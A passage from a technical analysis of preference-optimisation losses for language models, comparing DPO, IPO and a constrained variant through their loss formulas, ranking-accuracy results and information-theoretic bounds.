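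Preferences that only look unanimous cause the same problem. As Chen, Malladi and colleagues note, most preference datasets contain just one judgement per pair or just the majority's choice. A preference that 75% of people share then looks the same as one that everybody shares. If the policy is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, it can keep lowering its training loss by increasing every margin without limit. Azar and colleagues argue that standard RLHF is less affected because its reward model usually underfits the data, which keeps the rewards finite.

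Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), puts the probability of winning in the place of the Bradley–Terry reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the incentive to move the policy is limited. With $\beta$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

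DPO always rewards a larger margin, but IPO has a target margin and penalises the policy for exceeding it. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, IPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by $p-\tfrac12$. This margin is 0.25 when people prefer A 75% of the time and 0.5 when they always do. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 148.

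IPO is designed to stop at a policy whose implicit rewards give a bound of only 0.32 bits when we use them to predict the label as DPO does, although a full bit is available. Maximising the bound would not justify stopping so early, so the justification has to come from the wish to stay near the reference model.

The information-theoretic reading does help when people only appear to always agree. In that case, excessive margins lower the held-out bound, as in the earlier table, so a drop in the bound shows that training has gone too far. But if people really do always agree, the held-out loss also keeps falling, even when training has gone too far.

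IPO's sounder theory hasn't always led to better models. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1% for DPO. DPO may avoid the worst of the problem because training ends long before the margins become infinite. Still, the paper cites work by Fisch and colleagues (2024) showing that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity and often leave even the chosen responses with almost no probability.

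### Low loss and wrong rankings

A policy generates text by sampling from $\pi_\theta$, but the DPO loss depends on the ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy itself gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

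They also calculated how well each model would do if it had optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. The table covers pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the ideal figures are medians over a range of $\beta$ values. The "per token" columns compare average log-probabilities, and the others compare the probabilities of whole responses.

| Model | Actual, per token (%) | Ideal, per token (%) | Actual, whole response (%) | Ideal, whole response (%) |
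|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54 | 98 | 42 | 99 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53 | 97 | 42 | 99 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54 | 73 | 40 | 93 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53 | 97 | 40 | 99 |

The gap between actual and ideal accuracy ranges from 19 to 59 points.

The main obstacle to this explanation is the reference model's ranking of the responses. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ nats higher than that of the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly only if its margin is at least $\beta c$, which means its loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=20$, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.127. But if 75% of people prefer the chosen response, the margin that minimises the expected loss is $\log 3$, which can reverse a lead of only about 11 nats. A policy can therefore minimise the DPO loss, make the information bound exact,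 and still be more likely to write the response that most people reject.

When Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the drop in loss came from larger margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

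This is less damaging to DPO than it may seem. The KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's behaviour, including the higher probability it gives to some phrasings than others. The probability of a whole response also falls with length, so a good long answer can be far less likely than a poor short one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues say they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their figures for ideal ranking accuracy may also be too high, because they treated a unanimous vote as an almost certain preference, which justifies reversing nearly any ranking. The study does establish that a model can learn a lot about which response people prefer without becoming more likely to write it than the alternative.

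### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang and colleagues base a theoretical objection on these wrong rankings. They argue that the derivation of DPO implicitly assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption fails when the reference model's lead for the rejected response, $c$, is at least as large as the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds for every pair.

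Where the assumption doesn't hold, they argue, the RLHF optimum still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one, while DPO continues to push the chosen one up. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have improved on the reference model but still rank the rejected response higher. DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens as the margin grows. They found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$.

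The "only if" half of the claim is wrong, because RLHF and DPO can agree even when the assumption fails. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and 75% of people prefer the first. With $\beta=1$, the RLHF optimum triples the odds of the first response from 1/9 to 1/3, which gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. This violates the assumption, since the response that most people prefer is still less likely. But the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is $\log 3$, which gives the same probabilities.

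*Conditional Equivalence* accepts in its appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. The proof that the objectives differ relies on lowering the loss by increasing the chosen response's probability. This works only if every label for the pair favours the same response, because a larger margin then always lowers the loss, whether or not the assumption holds. The disagreement between the methods therefore comes from labels that look certain, the problem Azar and colleagues describe, not from the reference model's ranking.

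The exact figure of 45.5% also depends on how one measures the reward. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was only 0.20, so the average difference was 0.02. In the Bradley–Terry model, this would mean that the better response wins just 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably on a compressed scale. If people preferred the better response 75% of the time, dividing by $\beta$ would give 11 nats instead of 0.20. Even that is small compared with the standard deviation of the reference model's log-probability differences, which was 47 nats, so wrong rankings would still be common.

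To prevent them, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation. They abbreviate it to CPO, but it isn't the CPO in the earlier tables, whose name stands for contrastive preference optimisation. The method adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. With some approximations, this leads to a DPO loss with a required lead:

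$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\text{margin}-\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The formula can't work for long responses if taken literally. If each response has a probability of $e^{-100}$ and $\gamma=0.25$, the required lead is about $10^{43}$. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities, such as per-token averages.

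On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the constrained method reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. Its lead was larger on Arena-Hard, where it scored 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. Yang and colleagues used $\gamma=0.25$, the value that gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score in their sensitivity test, so the AlpacaEval 2 comparison may overstate the method's advantage.

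Deliberately degrading the reference model, by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, made the difference much greater. DPO's length-controlled win rate was between 15.5% and 17.2%, while the constrained method scored between 24.3% and 27.6%. So a poor reference model does harm DPO in practice, even though the two objectives can share an optimum. But correcting wrong rankings doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. A simpler variant changed DPO's reference term so that the reference model never favoured the rejected response. It scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for the constrained method with the same judge.

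### Responses outside the dataset

Any dataset covers so few responses that it matters a lot how the implicit reward scores new ones. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lin and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward generalises significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the test data come from a different distribution.

The information bound doesn't explain this difference. Both kinds of model usually minimise the same logistic loss, so the same bound applies to both. But an explicit reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole response, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-ratios token by token. Two such models could reach the same bound on familiar data and then disagree about unfamiliar responses, much as the two types of image encoder reached the same bound but differed in accuracy. Measuring the bound on the new data would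 show that one model has failed, but wouldn't explain the failure.

### What the reading predicts beyond the gradient

Most of the distinctive behaviour of InfoPO and MIO can be explained without information theory, by differentiating each loss to see how strongly it raises or lowers a response's probability. InfoPO lowers the probability of a rejected response less strongly as that response becomes unlikely, and MIO raises the probability of a chosen response more strongly if that probability drops. NCA shows that the MIO loss can also be derived without mutual information.

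Knowing the estimators saves some work because we can tell in advance which losses do not constrain the total probability of the listed responses. But this follows from how density ratios are estimated, whether or not the ratio is related to mutual information.

The gradient on a single pair does not determine where training will end up. For a given pair of texts, it is the same whether the rejected response came from a weaker model, came from the same model or was written for another prompt. The optimal policy depends on the distributions from which the pairs are drawn. For MIPO, an analysis of these distributions predicts that the policy's responses will carry more information about their prompts, even though nobody has judged any response. The gains in personalisation fit that prediction.

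A stronger prediction is that the sampling method required by an information bound should also work best in training, but the evidence counts against it. To bound the information that a personalised answer carries about the user, the rejected response should be an answer to the same question for another user picked at random. On Multifaceted Bench, Qwen2.5-1.5B did much better when the rejected answers were instead written without any description of a user, even though such generic answers are not a random sample of the model's personalised ones and so do not meet the bound's requirement.

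Tschannen and colleagues point to a similar case in speech, where van den Oord and colleagues got better results with negative samples from the same speaker, even though the bound requires a mixture of all speakers. Tschannen and colleagues also showed, using Gaussian variables, that dependent negatives can push both InfoNCE and NWJ estimates above the true mutual information. They suggest that metric learning better explains these methods' success. Metric learning trains a model to place matching items closer together than mismatched ones, and researchers in that field have long known that the choice of mismatched items matters.

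The experiment with two encoders at the same value of the bound could be adapted to preference training. One could train several policies with DPO, using different values of $\beta$, stop each at the same held-out loss, and ask people to compare the responses. All the policies would have extracted the same amount of information about the labels. If that amount determines how good a policy is, people should like the policies' responses about equally.
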